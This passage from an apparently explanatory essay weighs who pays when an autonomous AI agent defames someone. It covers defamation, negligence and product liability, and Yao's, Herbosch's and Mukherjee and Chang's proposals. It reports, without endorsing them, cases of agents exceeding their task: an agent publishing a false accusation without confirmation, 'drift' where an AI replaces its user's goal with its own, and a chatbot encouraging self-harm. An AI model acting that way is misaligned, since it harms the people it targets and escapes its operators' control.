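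A private person generally has to prove only negligence. A jury would probably find that Ines had been careful enough, but the claim against Paul is much stronger. He could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence, and the warning he ignored would make it hard to believe that he didn't foresee the accusation.

The borrower would also have to persuade the court that the operator published the post. Paul gave the agent his account and let it post freely, which is a good reason to treat its posts as his. Ines had tried to prevent this, so her case is less clear. The borrower is unlikely to get compensation from the forum, because US law generally protects websites that only host what others post.

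English law has traditionally not required fault for defamation, so a careful operator like Ines would be at greater risk there, although defences exist.

A separate negligence claim would add little in California. The law of ordinary negligence seldom compensates people for damage to their reputation alone, and US courts are reluctant to let claimants use it to avoid the fault rules for defamation. A negligence claim would be much more useful if the agent had broken into the borrower's computer and deleted files.

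A product liability claim would be little better. The borrower would have to convince a California court that the model or framework is a product and that the defect lies in its design, not just in the words it produced. Even then, product liability normally covers only injury and property damage. If the events took place in the EU under the new directive, the borrower could claim from a manufacturer for medically recognised depression caused by a defect, including income lost through the illness. A borrower who stayed well but lost a job because the employer believed the accusation would have no claim under the directive.

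Paul's victim therefore has a reasonable claim against Paul, if Paul can pay. Ines's victim may have no claim against anyone, even though the accusation was false and did the same damage. A victim who cannot find out who runs the agent is no better off than Ines's victim, even if the operator was careless.

### Proposals for dividing the cost

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law needs only targeted changes. He considers AI agents mostly similar to other products, and notes that courts have dealt with similar uncertainty in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Some courts compensate such patients for the lost chance. Under this approach, the victims of a careless operator who raises the rate of insults from 2% to 3% would each receive a third of their loss instead of nothing.

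Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In US law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. For a design defect, by contrast, victims often have to show that a safer design was available. The manufacturing category is hard to apply to a model because every copy has the same training, so there is no properly made copy to compare with a faulty one. A victim would also have to show that the data were inadequate and contributed to the harm, which is hard when the act is rare and the operator's files also influenced it.

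Yao proposes that courts look at how the human and the AI system shared the planning. The proposal distinguishes three types of interaction and divides the second by who carries out the plan.

| Interaction | Example | Closest existing rule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person directs each step | Defective products and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning: the AI carries out a person's goal | The Davos sponsorship | Independent contractors | Mainly the developer or deployer; the user shares the cost if they knowingly gave the agent wide authority |
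| Collaborative planning: a person carries out the AI's advice | The invented cases in *Mata* | Professional malpractice | The professional, if the system made its uncertainty clear; otherwise the developer may share the cost |
| Autonomous drift: the AI replaces the goal with its own | A companion chatbot moves towards encouraging self-harm | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer, without proof of carelessness |

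Yao uses "drift" for a change of goal during a task. To classify a harmful step, courts would check the logs for a chain of subgoals linking it to something the human wanted. Yao regards the MJ Rathbun attack as a mixed case. The operator delegated a lawful goal, the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack, and publishing it without confirmation raised a question about the design. The operator's share of the liability would depend on how much autonomy they had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored warning signs.

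Yao's comparisons do not fully support shifting the cost to developers. A human contractor, or an employee who abandons the job, can still be sued. Software cannot, so somebody else has to pay, and the old rules do not establish that it should be the developer. In the companion chatbot example, the user was also the victim, so it is of little help in deciding whether an operator should escape paying a stranger. Operators might also benefit from supervising less, because having less control over the agent's methods counts in their favour. Yao limits this by making operators share the cost if they knowingly accept a risk, but courts would have to apply that limit strictly to people like Paul.

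The proposal also relies on good logs. If records are incomplete, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled them. OpenClaw's files are on the operator's computer, but the framework's makers decided what to record, so each could blame the other for a gap.

Mukherjee and Chang's operational agency method uses an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The way the system pursues goals serves as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features indicate the standard of care. A diagram then maps how developers, people who fine-tuned the model, deployers and users influenced the act, so that a court can apportion fault among them without making the AI system a defendant.

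Inferring a person's fault from the system's features is the weak point. An agent may persistently pursue a quarrel that its operator never wanted. That persistence is better evidence of how the developer trained the agent, but it may reflect a general skill that the developer had good reason to teach. A diagram also cannot apportion a harm among causes that produce it only in combination. The court would still have to decide whose choice was unreasonable.

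Strict liability with insurance avoids most of these disputes. The party designated by law, such as the operator or developer, pays for harm regardless of fault, and insurance spreads the cost. Sam would receive compensation, and Ines would pay a premium instead of a large bill. Stanford HAI suggests that people might have to buy a policy before authorising an agent to speak in public, much as drivers do. Yao reports that the insurer HSB introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

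Yao's main objection is that insurance alone can make people less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurers could respond by charging less for agents that need approval before publishing, but they would first have to estimate the risk. An agent that runs 20,800 sessions a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defaming someone in each will do so about twice a year. If one such post in a hundred leads to a claim of $10,000, the expected cost is about $208 a year. If the chance of defamation is 1 in a million per session, the expected cost is about $2 a year. No insurer can yet measure such rates reliably for a particular agent, and the operator can change them by editing a file.

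In the United States, the Constitution would also limit strict liability in the defamation example. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may not hold publishers liable for defamation without fault, at least when the statement concerns a matter of public interest. A legislature could still set up a fund to compensate victims without holding anyone liable, but careful operators would then help pay for the harm that careless ones cause.
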